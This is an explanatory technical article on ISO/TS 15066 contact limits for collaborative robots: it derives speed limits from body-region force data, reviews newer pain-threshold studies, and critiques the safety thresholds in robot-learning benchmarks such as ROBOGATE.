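The specification's body model, which *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reprints, lists a force limit, a tissue stiffness and an effective mass for each body region. Four of the regions are:

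| Body region | Force limit, sustained press (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 150 | 4.4 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 35 | 40 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 |

These force limits apply to *quasi-static contact*, a sustained press or clamp. A *transient contact* is a brief blow from which the body part can recoil. For transient contact, the specification doubles the force and pressure limits everywhere except at the skull, forehead and face.

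*Effective mass* is the mass with which a robot or body part acts in a collision, measured at the contact point and along the direction of impact. It can differ greatly from actual mass. Zanella and colleagues give the example of the forearm, which weighs about 1.4 kg but has an effective mass of 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. The thigh weighs about 9.8 kg but has an effective mass of 75 kg because a standing person can't pull the leg away from a blow.

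Anyone calculating a real limit should copy the inputs from the standard itself, because secondary tables contain errors. In Zanella and colleagues' speed table, for example, the speed for the back is consistent with the specification's force limit of 210 N, but the speed for the chest corresponds to a limit of about 155 N instead of 140 N.

### From a force limit to a maximum speed

The robot has to be slow enough before it touches anyone, because a reaction to the contact comes too late to soften the initial impact. Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues explain in *Safe Robot Reflexes* that the motion and masses of the robot and the body part determine the force of this impact, and that the controller can't reduce it. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) makes the same point about robots that detect a contact from their motor currents and then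 stop. A learned policy therefore needs a speed limit even if it detects contact very well.

The specification models the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has effective mass m_robot, the body part has effective mass m_human, and the spring has the stiffness k of the tissue. The robot moves at speed v relative to the body part.

As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up until both move at the same speed, v*. At that moment, the spring is at its shortest and the force is at its highest. Total momentum stays constant, so:

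m_robot × v = (m_robot + m_human) × v*

The spring now holds the kinetic energy that the two masses have lost. Subtracting their remaining energy, ½ (m_robot + m_human) v*², from the robot's original ½ m_robot v² leaves:

½ m v², where m = 1 / (1/m_robot + 1/m_human)

The quantity m is called the *reduced mass*, and it is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A spring that pushes back with force F holds an energy of F² / (2k). With F at its limit, this is the most energy that the body region may absorb, as *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) sets out. Equating the two energies and solving for v gives the maximum speed:

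v = F / √(k × m)

The speed limit is proportional to the force limit and inversely proportional to the square root of the reduced mass, so halving the reduced mass raises the permitted speed by about 41%.

ISO/TS 15066 derives the limit for a fully inelastic collision, in which the robot and the body part don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks when the tissue is most compressed and a later rebound can't change that peak. Their result addresses critics' objection that real collisions are rarely fully inelastic.

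The robot's effective mass is still missing. The specification approximates it as half the mass M of all moving parts plus the payload m_L:

m_robot = M/2 + m_L

### A worked case: the chest

Suppose a robot has 16 kg of moving parts and carries a 2 kg payload. Its effective mass is 16/2 + 2 = 10 kg. The chest has an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm, or 25,000 N/m.

For a blow from which the person can recoil, the force limit is twice 140 N, or 280 N. The reduced mass is 1 / (1/10 + 1/40) = 8 kg, so the maximum speed is:

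v = 280 / √(25,000 × 8) = 280 / 447 = 0.63 m/s

If the person has a wall behind them, the chest can't recoil. Zanella and colleagues treat a trapped body part as infinitely heavy, which makes 1/m_human zero and leaves the robot's full 10 kg as the reduced mass. The force limit is also back at 140 N:

v = 140 / √(25,000 × 10) = 140 / 500 = 0.28 m/s

The same robot may therefore move more than twice as fast where there is nothing it could press a person against, so rearranging the workspace is one of the easiest ways to gain speed.

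The formula leaves out the motors, since it treats the robot as a mass that coasts into the person. If a stiffly controlled arm reached the limit of 140 N and carried on at 0.28 m/s for just 0.02 seconds, it would compress the chest by another 5.6 mm and double the force. Where someone could get trapped, the robot therefore needs a cap on how hard it can keep pushing as well as a low speed. According to Vorndamme and colleagues, most real injuries, and deaths especially, come from this later crushing phase. They add that an emergency reaction can also create a hazard, because an arm that stops immediately may leave the person clamped.

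### Small contact areas

The calculation so far used only the force limit, which suits a broad, blunt contact. For a small contact area, the pressure limit is stricter. Behrens and Pliske describe how the two limits combine. The permitted force grows in proportion to the contact area A until it reaches the force limit, and stays there for all larger areas:

permitted force = the smaller of p_max × A and F_max

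The pressure limit at the breastbone is 120 N/cm² for a sustained press. It permits the same force as the 140 N force limit when the contact area is 140 / 120 = 1.17 cm², and it is the stricter limit for smaller areas. At 1 cm², it permits only 120 N, which lowers the maximum speed for a trapped chest to 120 / 500 = 0.24 m/s.

| Contact with the chest | Permitted force (N) | Reduced mass (kg) | Maximum speed (m/s) |
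|---|---|---|---|
| Blow, broad surface | 280 | 8 | 0.63 |
| Blow, 1 cm² | 240 | 8 | 0.54 |
| Trapped, broad surface | 140 | 10 | 0.28 |
| Trapped, 1 cm² | 120 | 10 | 0.24 |

Zanella and colleagues describe the permitted speed as proportional to the contact area. On the chest, this holds only up to 1.17 cm², and a larger area doesn't raise the permitted speed further. The calculation also assumes even pressure, but edges concentrate it, so a real check needs a pressure-sensitive film as well as a force sensor.

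The calculation would give limits of 60 N and 0.12 m/s for a gripper corner with an area of 0.5 cm², but those limits would not be valid. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske et al., 2022) classifies contact areas of that size as sharp, and ISO/TS 15066 rules out sharp contact altogether, so the designer has to round or cover the corner.

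### Deciding whether a body part could be trapped

With the 10 kg robot, trapping raises the reduced mass from 8 to 10 kg for the chest, but from 0.57 to 10 kg for a hand, because a free hand has an effective mass of only 0.6 kg. A force limit of 140 N therefore gives a maximum speed of 0.68 m/s for a free hand and 0.16 m/s for a hand lying on a table under the gripper. In this model, a robot that hit the trapped hand at 0.68 m/s would press on it with nearly 590 N, more than four times the limit.

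Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 doesn't make this correction. It lowers the force limit for a sustained press but still uses the mass of a free hand in the formula. They conclude that the specification may underestimate the risk to trapped body parts, particularly hands, arms and the neck.

Inconsistent definitions add to the problem. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found in their paper *ISO/TS 15066* that the specification of the same name defines quasi-static contact in two ways. The first definition covers any contact with a body part that can't move away, while the second also requires the force to last for an extended time. Many robots back away as soon as they detect a collision, so a blow to a hand on a table may last only a fraction of a second. Such a contact is quasi-static under only the first definition. A guide from the testing company TÜV Austria,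 which the paper quotes, treats a contact as transient if it lasts at most 0.5 seconds and the person can withdraw afterwards.

For a UR10e, a common collaborative arm, the calculated speed limit was 1.25 m/s for a hand that was free to move and 0.28 m/s for one that was fixed. With a hand-written program, an engineer can trace the arm's path and look for places where it might trap someone. A learned policy may take a different path each time, so it is safer to assume that the arm could trap a hand against any surface within its reach, unless a guard or the shape of the workspace prevents it.

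### The protective separation distance

A robot under power and force limiting usually has to keep to its contact speed even when the nearest person is far away, a drawback that *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* attributes to most such methods. Speed and separation monitoring allows the robot to move faster as long as it can stop in time. In ISO/TS 15066, the distance it must keep is a sum of six terms:

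S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The calculation uses the reaction time T_r, from the moment a person comes within the sensor's range to the moment the robot starts to brake, and the stopping time T_s, from then until the robot stands still. The example below uses a hypothetical cell in which T_r is 0.1 s, T_s is 0.3 s and the robot moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The person walks at 1.6 m/s, the specification's default when their actual speed is not measured.

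| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person walks until the robot stands still | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| S_r | Distance the robot travels before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| S_s | Braking distance at a constant deceleration | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| C | How far a person can reach past the sensor's boundary unseen | an arm's length, for a scanner at leg height | 0.85 |
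| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | from the sensor's data sheet | 0.10 |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's position | from the robot's data sheet | 0.02 |
| S | Protective separation distance | sum | 1.86 |

The reaction time appears in two terms, because the person and the robot both keep moving until the brakes engage. If it rises by 0.2 s, the distance grows by:

0.2 × (1.6 + 1.0) = 0.52 m

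The total is then 2.38 m. A camera system that takes 0.3 s to recognise a person therefore needs half a metre more floor on every side of the robot than a scanner that takes 0.1 s.

Only delays in the chain that triggers the stop count towards T_r. If a separate scanner halts the arm, the policy's computing time doesn't count. If the policy itself must detect people and slow the arm, all of its delay counts, including the time the arm takes to execute any actions already sent to it. In that case, the whole chain would also have to be reliable enough to serve as a safety function.

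Slowing the robot to 0.25 m/s, with the same deceleration, cuts its stopping time to 0.075 s but reduces the separation distance only to 1.28 m. Of that distance, 0.97 m comes from C, Z_d and Z_r, which stay the same at any speed. A sensor that detects arms as well as legs could reduce the distance more than slowing the robot does.

The braking terms must use worst-case values for the specific robot, since a heavy load or an outstretched arm lengthens the stop. The formula applies to the closest moving point, which may be the elbow or the end of a held object. Because S changes with speed, each distance recorded in a trial should be compared with S at that moment.

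### Do the force limits really mark the onset of pain?

The separation distance depends on timing and geometry, which a team can measure in its own cell. The force and pressure limits come from a small number of human studies, and the results of newer studies conflict with them.

The largest set of new data comes from Behrens and colleagues, who tested 112 people at 28 places on the body. They pinched volunteers with a hand-cranked press and struck them with a pendulum, raising the load until the volunteer reported slight pain. None of the volunteers was injured, even slightly. The paper also cites early findings that bruising or swelling starts at roughly three times the force at which pain starts. On this evidence, a limit set at the onset of pain is well below the force that causes injury.

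However, the existing force limits may be above the onset of pain. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2024) measured the force at which blows to the upper arm and thigh became painful for 37 men aged 19 to 32, using a rounded and a wedge-shaped striker. Compared at the same 75th percentile, these results and those of Behrens and colleagues are all below the specification's values.

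| Contact | ISO/TS 15066 (N) | Behrens and colleagues (N) | Han and colleagues (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breastbone, pinching | 140 | 80 | not tested |
| Breastbone, blow | 280 | 110 | not tested |
| Upper arm, blow | 300 | 110 | 168 (wedge), 272 (rounded) |
| Thigh, blow | 440 | 200 | 255 (wedge), 311 (rounded) |

The two new studies also differ, probably because of how they applied the load. Behrens and colleagues strapped down the body part and struck it with a foam-covered disc 30 mm across. Han and colleagues left the limb free, used larger metal surfaces, and found lower thresholds with a wedge than with a rounded striker. This suggests that a single force value per body region can't be right for every shape of robot.

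Han and colleagues relate the specification's force limits for blows to the onset of injury, which would explain why these limits are so much higher. It would also mean that the safety margin is much thinner than the term "pain limit" implies. If injury starts at three times the pain threshold, a blow to the breastbone would begin to bruise at about 330 N, not far above the permitted 280 N. This estimate is rough because few studies have looked for the onset of injury in living people.

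In the worked case, the newer breastbone limits lower the speed limit for a blow from 0.63 to 0.25 m/s and for a trapped chest from 0.28 to 0.16 m/s. For a trapped chest with a 1 cm² contact area, the proposed pressure limit of 50 N/cm² lowers the speed limit from 0.24 to 0.10 m/s.

The pressure limits from Mainz may be too high. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz test with the same type of probe on a control group of 11 people, and the Mainz pressures at the 90th percentile were on average nearly three times as high as theirs. Behrens and Pliske report that the forces in the two studies were much closer, so the gap probably comes from how the Mainz team measured or processed pressure rather than from tougher volunteers. At the abdomen, for example, the Mainz results combine a peak pressure of 335 N/cm² with a force of only 36 N, although soft tissue should spread the load over the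 probe's face of about 2 cm².

Eleven people are a small group, and both laboratories had to estimate the pressure at the probe's rounded edges, where their sensor film didn't reach. But *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019), a study of 90 Korean men tested at 15 places on the body, also reports values much closer to the control group's than to those from Mainz. Behrens and Pliske recommended replacing the Mainz limits in future standards. According to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 nevertheless adopted the old limits unchanged. DGUV reports that the standards committees have the newer results and will consider them in the next revision.

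Until then, a team that follows the published standard can claim conformity with it but shouldn't promise that contact will be painless. Where the task allows, the newer, lower values are better for contact with the trunk.

### Whose pain, and how brief a blow?

The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults. Behrens and colleagues accepted only people of working age and excluded anyone whose medical condition might cause complications or distort the results. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested 40 people, all healthy men. None of these samples supports a limit for children, frail patients or people with fragile bones, whom a robot in a home or hospital may well touch.

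Even among healthy workers, the appropriate limit depends on the ratio of men to women. Behrens and colleagues fitted a statistical model that includes sex and set their proposed limits for a workforce that is 70% male. Their limit for pinching at the breastbone is about 80 N, but the same model gives about 51 N for an all-female workforce and 97 N for an all-male one. A workplace with mostly female staff would need a lower limit to give its workers the same protection.

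Doubling the limits for brief blows is also a coarse rule. In the limits proposed by Behrens and colleagues, the ratio of the blow limit to the pinching limit averaged 1.8 for force (ranging from 1.1 to 2.7 across the body) and 2.8 for pressure (1.4 to 5.6). Doubling is therefore about right on average for force and cautious on average for pressure, but it allows too much force at some places on the body. At the breastbone, the proposed limits of 80 N for pinching and 110 N for blows give a ratio of about 1.4. If the worked case kept the specification's 140 N and used this ratio, the speed limit for a blow would be 0.43 m/s.

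### When the robot is heavier than its formula

The robot's effective mass depends on its pose and on the direction of the blow. An almost straight arm that pushes along its own length brings much more mass to a collision than one that swings sideways. The approximation M/2 + m_L gives the same value for both. A more exact formula uses the robot's dynamics:

m_u = 1 / (uᵀ J M_q⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

Here u is the direction of contact, J is the matrix that converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point, and M_q describes how the arm's mass resists movement at each joint in its current pose.

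Zanella and colleagues compared the two formulas for a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, in many poses and directions. The approximation gave speed limits between 56% and 90% of the average from the exact formula, depending on the body region. It is therefore too cautious most of the time, but it is unsafe in poses where the true effective mass is higher than the approximated value. If the robot in the worked case had an effective mass of 20 kg instead of 10 kg, hitting a trapped chest at the permitted 0.28 m/s would produce 198 N instead of 140 N.

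Measurements on real robots confirm that the calculation can underestimate the contact force. Kirschner and colleagues ran four commercial arms into a measuring device set up to represent a trapped hand. They chose speeds that, according to the formula for a fixed hand, would keep the force within 280 N. Five of the eight measurements exceeded this limit, and the highest was 427 N. For the Franka arm, they also tried the exact effective mass, which allowed a higher speed, and the force reached 413 N in one position and 347 N in the other.

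They report the opposite error for the back, where the formula appeared to overestimate the force in most tests. That finding is weaker because their stated inputs for the Franka arm give 1.02 m/s for the 420 N limit, but their table lists a test speed of 0.63 m/s. At 0.63 m/s, the formula predicts about 260 N, and they measured 300 N and 237 N.

Kirschner and colleagues recommend measuring force for short blows to a trapped body part rather than relying on the formula. Measuring devices use springs to stand in for human tissue. *Collaborative Robotics* (Falco, Marvel and Norcross, 2012) describes this approach and an early prototype. The springs don't always match the stiffness of the body region, so IFA, the DGUV's research institute, publishes a table for converting the readings.

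Kirschner and colleagues needed about 0.87 hours of testing to find a safe speed for one contact point and one body part, and estimated 5.2 hours for three points and two body parts. A learned policy can bring many more than three parts of the arm into contact with a person, so testing them all would take even longer. A practical compromise is to use the formula for a first estimate, then test the poses with the highest effective mass and the places where someone could get trapped.

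### Sharp tools and robot hands

The force and pressure limits assume a blunt surface, so they can't be used to derive a safe speed for a robot holding a knife, a screwdriver or broken glass. Lowering the speed until the formula gives an acceptable force would misuse the formula, because a blade can cut at a force that would be painless from a flat pad. The remedies are to cover the edge, point it away from people or keep people out of reach. A policy that picks up whatever a user names may pick up a sharp object in the middle of a trial, so the limit has to change with the object.

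Multi-fingered hands also fit the model poorly. Leading designs have around 20 independently driven joints, according to Pei, and the gaps between fingers can trap skin or a child's finger. The squeezing force comes mainly from the motors rather than a moving mass, so a speed limit does little to reduce it. Small fingertips also concentrate the load. One hand in Pei's survey can press with 34.4 N at a fingertip, only a quarter of the chest's force limit, but through a hard edge of 0.25 cm² this would be about 138 N/cm², above the pressure limit. A team using such a hand should measure grip force and pressure directly by closing the fingers on a test object the size of a human finger.

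### The case for simple, conservative limits

One possible response to so many uncertain inputs is to build a robot that detects which body part it might hit, calculates its current effective mass and adjusts its speed. Zanella and colleagues calculate a limit of 0.10 m/s for a Franka arm in the worst case, a trapped face. They find that the same arm may move more than ten times as fast if it can rule out trapping and could hit only a less sensitive region, such as the trunk or an arm. Because the limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the effective mass, a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg would be limited to about 0.075 m/s in the worst case.

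Most factories nevertheless use fixed limits. Zanella and colleagues attribute this partly to the limited reliability of systems that track people and partly to small firms' preference for cheap, simple solutions. Both reasons are stronger for learned policies. An adaptive limit depends on cameras and software to identify the body part at risk, and an error could let the robot move toward someone's face at a speed allowed only for the chest. A fixed limit requires no information about the scene, so a separate controller can apply it to every command from the policy, including unexpected ones.

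A fixed limit is conservative only if it covers the most sensitive body region within reach, the pose and payload with the highest effective mass, the smallest contact area and any place where the robot could trap someone. It must also hold for the elbow and forearm as well as the gripper. If the resulting speed is too low for the job, the team can raise the limit with physical changes, such as a lighter arm, a wider pad, more clearance from walls or a layout that keeps heads out of reach. It can also switch to speed and separation monitoring, which lets the robot move faster while nobody is near.

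## Checking where a pass mark comes from

Readers can trace the speed limit of 0.28 m/s for a trapped chest to a force limit, a tissue stiffness and an effective mass, and can dispute each of them. Few robot-learning papers explain their thresholds well enough for readers to do the same. A paper may cite ISO/TS 15066 in its introduction and stop its trials when the force reaches 30 N, and many readers will assume that the 30 N comes from the standard. If it doesn't, a pass under that limit is no evidence that the robot meets the standard.

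### Five possible origins

To check where a pass mark comes from, a reader can first look for the number in the standard that the paper cites, along with its unit and the contact or function it applies to. If the number isn't there, the next step is to look for a calculation that starts from a number in the standard. If there is no calculation, the authors may have used a limit meant for something else, or taken a rating from a manufacturer's data sheet. Otherwise they chose the number themselves, whether or not they say so.

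| Origin | Example | What a pass can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in a standard | 140 N for a sustained press on the chest | A claim to meet that requirement, for the people and contacts it covers | Safety from other hazards |
| Calculated from a standard | 0.28 m/s for a trapped chest and a 10 kg effective mass | The same claim, if the inputs fit this robot and measurements agree | A claim about another arm, payload or tool |
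| Proxy threshold | The workplace chest limit applied to a hospital patient | A rough warning level, with reasons for the substitution | A claim to meet the standard |
| Hardware rating | The maximum joint torque on a data sheet | A claim that the robot stays within its own ratings | Any claim about people, whom a robot can hurt well below its ratings |
| Convention | A success rate of at least 92% | A comparison of policies under the same rule | Any claim about harm |

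The origin of a pass mark determines which claim a pass can support, but a good origin doesn't make the number right. The pressure limits from Mainz are in a published standard and may still be too high, while a pass mark set by convention can happen to be very cautious.

The measured quantity needs the same check as the limit. A team that takes 140 N from the standard but measures force only at the wrist and ignores peaks shorter than half a second has changed the requirement, even though the number is the same. A team that uses a proxy threshold should also explain whether the substitution is likely to make the limit too strict or too lenient. These checks also apply to the 200 N limit in SafeVLA-Bench, which is discussed in the next section.

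### ROBOGATE's five thresholds

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) presents a simulation tool that passes or fails a robot policy before it goes into a factory. To pass, a policy must meet five "hard thresholds" at once. Kim describes these thresholds as "derived from industrial safety standards", which makes the tool a good candidate for the full check.

| Metric | Threshold | Origin | What a safety limit would need |
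|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | At least 92% | Convention | A different quantity, since success does not measure harm |
| Collisions | None | Convention | Force, pressure and the body region struck |
| Drop rate | At most 3% | Convention | The object's weight, the height of the fall and who could be below |
| Mean cycle time | At most 1.1 times the baseline | Convention | A maximum speed near people |
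| Missed grasps | At most 1.2 times the baseline | Convention | Evidence that a miss leads to dangerous contact |

Kim doesn't show how any of the thresholds were derived. The paper discusses ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 in only one sentence, where Kim writes that they provide safety requirements but "limited guidance on learned policy validation". Two paragraphs later, Kim claims that the thresholds derive from safety standards. The paper is dated March 2026, but its reference list gives the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, which ISO had replaced a year earlier.

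ISO/TS 15066 gives contact limits for force and pressure, and ISO 10218 sets requirements for safety functions. Neither sets a task success rate, a drop rate or a cycle time relative to another controller.

ROBOGATE's "no collisions" threshold is the one that sounds most like a safety requirement. It counts any touch between the arm and an object other than its target, regardless of force, whereas power and force limiting allows gentle contact. The threshold is therefore stricter than the standard about brushing against a box, but it doesn't limit how hard the arm may strike a hand. It is also less strict than it looks, because a policy that collides in 2% of trials has about a one-in-four chance of completing 68 trials without a collision.

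The cycle-time threshold could work against safety. Kim gives a baseline of 4.1 seconds, so a policy that takes 5 seconds because it slows down near obstacles would fail, even though slowing down makes it safer.

The threshold for missed grasps is 1.2 times the baseline's rate, so it depends entirely on the baseline. The scripted controller that Kim uses for comparison succeeded in all 68 scenarios, so it missed no grasps and the threshold is zero. A baseline that missed 20% of its grasps would let a policy miss 24%. A robot that worked continuously at 4.1 seconds a cycle and dropped 3% of its objects would drop about 26 an hour, which might be acceptable for foam blocks but not for steel castings above someone's feet.

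These thresholds can't support a claim about industrial safety standards, but they can still be useful as engineering targets. A factory may need 92% success for commercial reasons, and fixing the pass marks in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

### A score of 49 without a single success

ROBOGATE also gives each policy a Confidence Score from 0 to 100, which Kim presents as a single number for readiness to deploy:

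score = 30 × min(1, S/0.92) + 20 × T + 25 × K + 15 × S_edge + 10 × max(0, 1 + ΔS)

S is the success rate, S_edge is the success rate in difficult edge cases, and ΔS is the difference between the policy's success rate and the baseline's. T is 1 when the cycle time equals the baseline's and falls as the policy gets slower. K is 1 if the policy had no collisions and 0 otherwise.

Kim's fine-tuned version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 missed the object and failed in all 68 scenarios, and it scored 49. It earned all 25 points for avoiding collisions because it hit nothing, and it earned points for speed because its trials lasted only 2.2 seconds on average. Kim interprets the score as a sign of safer movement, but a robot that stood still would earn the same 25 points, and a policy isn't more trustworthy because it fails quickly.

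The formula doesn't produce 49. With no successes and a baseline of 100%, the terms for success, edge cases and difference from the baseline are all zero, and the other two add up to at most 45. The scripted controller's score is also wrong. Measured against itself as the baseline, it should score 100 if it had no collisions and at most 75 if it had any, but Kim reports 76. Kim also gives conflicting collision counts for Octo-Small, one of the VLA models tested, with 8 in one table and 14 in the appendix.

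Correcting the arithmetic would leave a worse problem, because the Confidence Score deducts the same 25 points for one collision as for sixty. Suppose a policy matches the baseline's cycle time, collides in 5 of the 68 scenarios, none of them edge cases, and succeeds in the rest. It would score about 74, two points below the scripted controller's reported score. The pass/fail gate doesn't have this weakness and would reject both this policy and GR00T. Anyone who sees a Confidence Score on its own should therefore ask for the five separate results.

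### An operating limit at which half the trials fail

Kim also turns test results into advice for users. From 20,000 simulated trials with a Franka arm, Kim estimates that the success rate reaches 50% at a friction coefficient of 0.49, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.55. The friction coefficient measures how well two surfaces grip each other. Kim then recommends using the arm only where the friction coefficient is above 0.49 and objects weigh less than 0.94 kg.

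The 50% point is useful for mapping where a controller begins to fail, but it makes a poor operating limit. About half of the trials at that friction fail, although ROBOGATE's own gate requires 92% success. Heavier objects lower the success rate further. Kim's model for the probability of success p, with friction μ and mass m in kilograms, is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.469 + 3.691 μ − 0.419 m − 1.400 μ m

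At the edge of both recommended limits, μ = 0.49 and m = 0.94, the right-hand side is −0.70, which gives a success rate of 33%. A success rate of 92% requires a right-hand side of 2.44. Even at the highest friction tested, 1.2, the model reaches that value only for objects lighter than about 0.25 kg. Kim also misreports the friction needed for 50% success with a 1 kg object as 0.62; the equation gives 0.82.

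These rates are averages over many conditions, including cluttered scenes and inaccurate joint positions, so a robot in a tidy factory cell might do better. Kim offers the limits as guidelines for learned policies, but all 20,000 trials used a scripted controller, and learned policies may fail at other friction values and for other reasons.

The limit also treats all failures alike. At low friction, the most common failure is running out of time, which may not hurt anyone. Above a friction of about 0.77, the most common is collision, which accounts for 43% of failures. Kim attributes this to firmer grasps also bringing more accidental contact with obstacles. The paper suggests fitting rubber-coated grippers, but these could therefore raise the success rate without reducing collisions.

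To set a better operating limit, the team would start from an acceptable rate of dangerous failures, such as contacts above a force limit. It would then find the friction at which the policy it plans to deploy meets that rate, allowing for statistical error.

### From 97.65% to 0 of 68

Kim's central finding is that the fine-tuned GR00T succeeded in 97.65% of trials on LIBERO-Spatial but in none of ROBOGATE's 68 scenarios. Its training data came from LIBERO-Spatial, a set of tabletop tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, while ROBOGATE's scenarios run in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim. The other six VLA entries, including GR00T without fine-tuning, also scored zero. All seven failed even in the 20 "nominal" scenarios, which had ordinary lighting and standard objects.

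Kim attributes the gap to differences in rendering, physics, objects and layout between the simulators. The paper rules out a fault in the test setup because the scripted controller succeeded in the same 68 scenarios. But a VLA model depends on camera images and on software that rescales its output, which are the parts of the setup most likely to be at fault. The scripted controller uses neither, because it calculates the joint angles that bring the gripper to a given position.

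Both the camera input and the action scaling are suspect. The fine-tuned GR00T takes two images, one from the front and one from the wrist, but Kim mentions only one camera view, captured from the screen. If the wrist view was missing, the model lacked the image that best shows the gap between gripper and object. The software also scales every model's position outputs by 0.02 m and its rotation outputs by 0.05 radians. A model trained with a different scale would reach too far or not far enough on every attempt. Kim suspects such a mismatch in SmolVLA, a smaller model that collided in 66 of the 68 scenarios, but not in the other models. Seven entries scored exactly zero, even in the easiest scenes, as they would if they shared a fault in the interface.

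Some of the drop could still be real. Kim cites *LIBERO-PRO*, a 2025 paper in which models that scored above 90% on LIBERO fell to nearly zero after changes such as moved objects or reworded instructions, all within the same simulator. Models that have memorised a layout would fail in ROBOGATE's scenes even with a perfect interface. The cause would then be the new layout rather than the new simulator, and Kim's comparison can't separate the two. Kim describes the environment and camera as held fixed in one passage, but later lists different objects, tables and camera placements.

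Simple checks could narrow down the cause:

- Replay the actions from a recorded LIBERO demonstration through ROBOGATE's software. If the hand doesn't follow the recorded path, the action scaling is wrong.
- Ask a person to do the task by remote control, using only the images and commands available to the model. If the person can't do it, the interface is probably at fault.
- Rebuild one LIBERO scene in Isaac Sim with both cameras in their original places. A failure there, after the interface has passed the other checks, would point to the simulator.

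Whatever the cause, the result shows that a high LIBERO score doesn't guarantee that a model will work in another installation, so buyers have to test it in their own. The result doesn't show that VLA models are dangerous in factories, or even that they can't do these tasks.

Kim's employer, AgentAI, makes ROBOGATE. The paper concludes that a dedicated validation layer is essential and advises running the full ROBOGATE suite before any deployment. A company that sells or promotes a test has an interest in models failing it, so independent replication would be especially valuable. The tool is open source, which should make this easier.

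### Two force limits, one with its arithmetic

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) do not claim that the 30 N force limit in *CompliantVLA-adaptor* comes from a standard. They gave existing VLA models a controller that lets the arm yield on contact, while a vision-language model chooses how stiff the arm should be. They tested it on simulated tasks such as inserting a peg and opening a drawer. A trial ended in failure if the force exceeded the limit three times in a row. Under this rule, the controller raised the average success rate from 9.86% to 17.29%.

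Zhang and colleagues say their 30 N limit reflects "typical safe interaction forces", but they cite no source. They want to prevent damage to objects and the robot, but they use the same limit for a peg, a drawer and a microwave oven, which are unlikely to break at the same force. The limit is therefore a convention. The same rule appears in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, and a figure that is repeated can come to look established although nobody has derived it.

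A force limit chosen by convention is adequate for the main comparison in *CompliantVLA-adaptor*, because each policy was tested against the same limit with and without the new controller. It can't show that the successful trials were safe or that the others would have broken anything. Repeating the analysis at 20, 40 and 50 N would show whether the improvement depends on the choice of limit. How strict the limit is also depends on whether it applies to the total force or to each of the three measured directions, since forces of 30 N in all three at once combine to a total of 52 N.

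Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *GentleHumanoid*, chose lower limits and showed how they compare with the standard. They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to yield when it hugs someone or helps a person stand up, with a force limit that the user can set between 5 and 15 N. The smallest contact they consider measures 0.5 by 0.5 cm, so the highest pressure is:

15 N / 0.25 cm² = 60 N/cm²

They compare this with ISO/TS 15066's pressure limits of 120 N/cm² for the chest and 160 N/cm² for the back and shoulders. For a hug, they assume a contact area of 16 cm², which gives a pressure of 0.3 to 0.9 N/cm², or about 3 to 9 kPa. They also cite measurements of children's hugs, which range from under 7 kPa for a soft hug to about 18 kPa for a strong one, and research on rehabilitation robots that recommends staying below 13 kPa for comfort.

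The range of 5 to 15 N was thus chosen for comfort and then compared with a standard, not calculated from it. At 120 N/cm², the standard would allow 30 N on the same small area. By the same arithmetic, the cut-off in *CompliantVLA-adaptor* would be exactly at the chest limit.

Lu and colleagues show their working, so readers can also find its weak points. The smallest case has a contact area of 0.25 cm², which counts as sharp, so it can't show that the robot meets the standard. Its pressure of 60 N/cm² is also above the newer limit of 50 N/cm² that Behrens and colleagues propose for a sustained press on the breastbone. A robot that hugs people or helps patients out of a chair is outside the workplaces that the standard covers, so the standard's limits are proxy thresholds here. The argument for an ordinary hug is much stronger, because its pressure of 0.9 N/cm² is less than a fiftieth of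 even the newer limit.

The robot also has to stay within the limit in practice. Lu and colleagues report occasional overshoots of 1 to 3 N on the real robot, and a force of 18 N would raise the pressure on the smallest area to 72 N/cm². They also set the limit to 10 N and had the robot hug a mannequin fitted with pressure sensors. The forces stayed bounded even when the mannequin was out of position, while two comparison policies either produced higher, less predictable forces or couldn't complete the hug. A mannequin test checks the quantity that the limit restricts, but it can't show what is comfortable for a frail person.

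### "Twenty times" the threshold of pain

The most widely reported comparison between a humanoid robot and a pain threshold comes from a lawsuit against the humanoid maker Figure AI. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued on 21 November 2025 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. He alleges that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

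Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint on an impact test Gruendel ran in July 2025. He alleges that the robot moved at "super-human speed" and produced a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". By his calculation, this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. Futurism identifies the robot as Figure 02, a model that had worked on a BMW assembly line.

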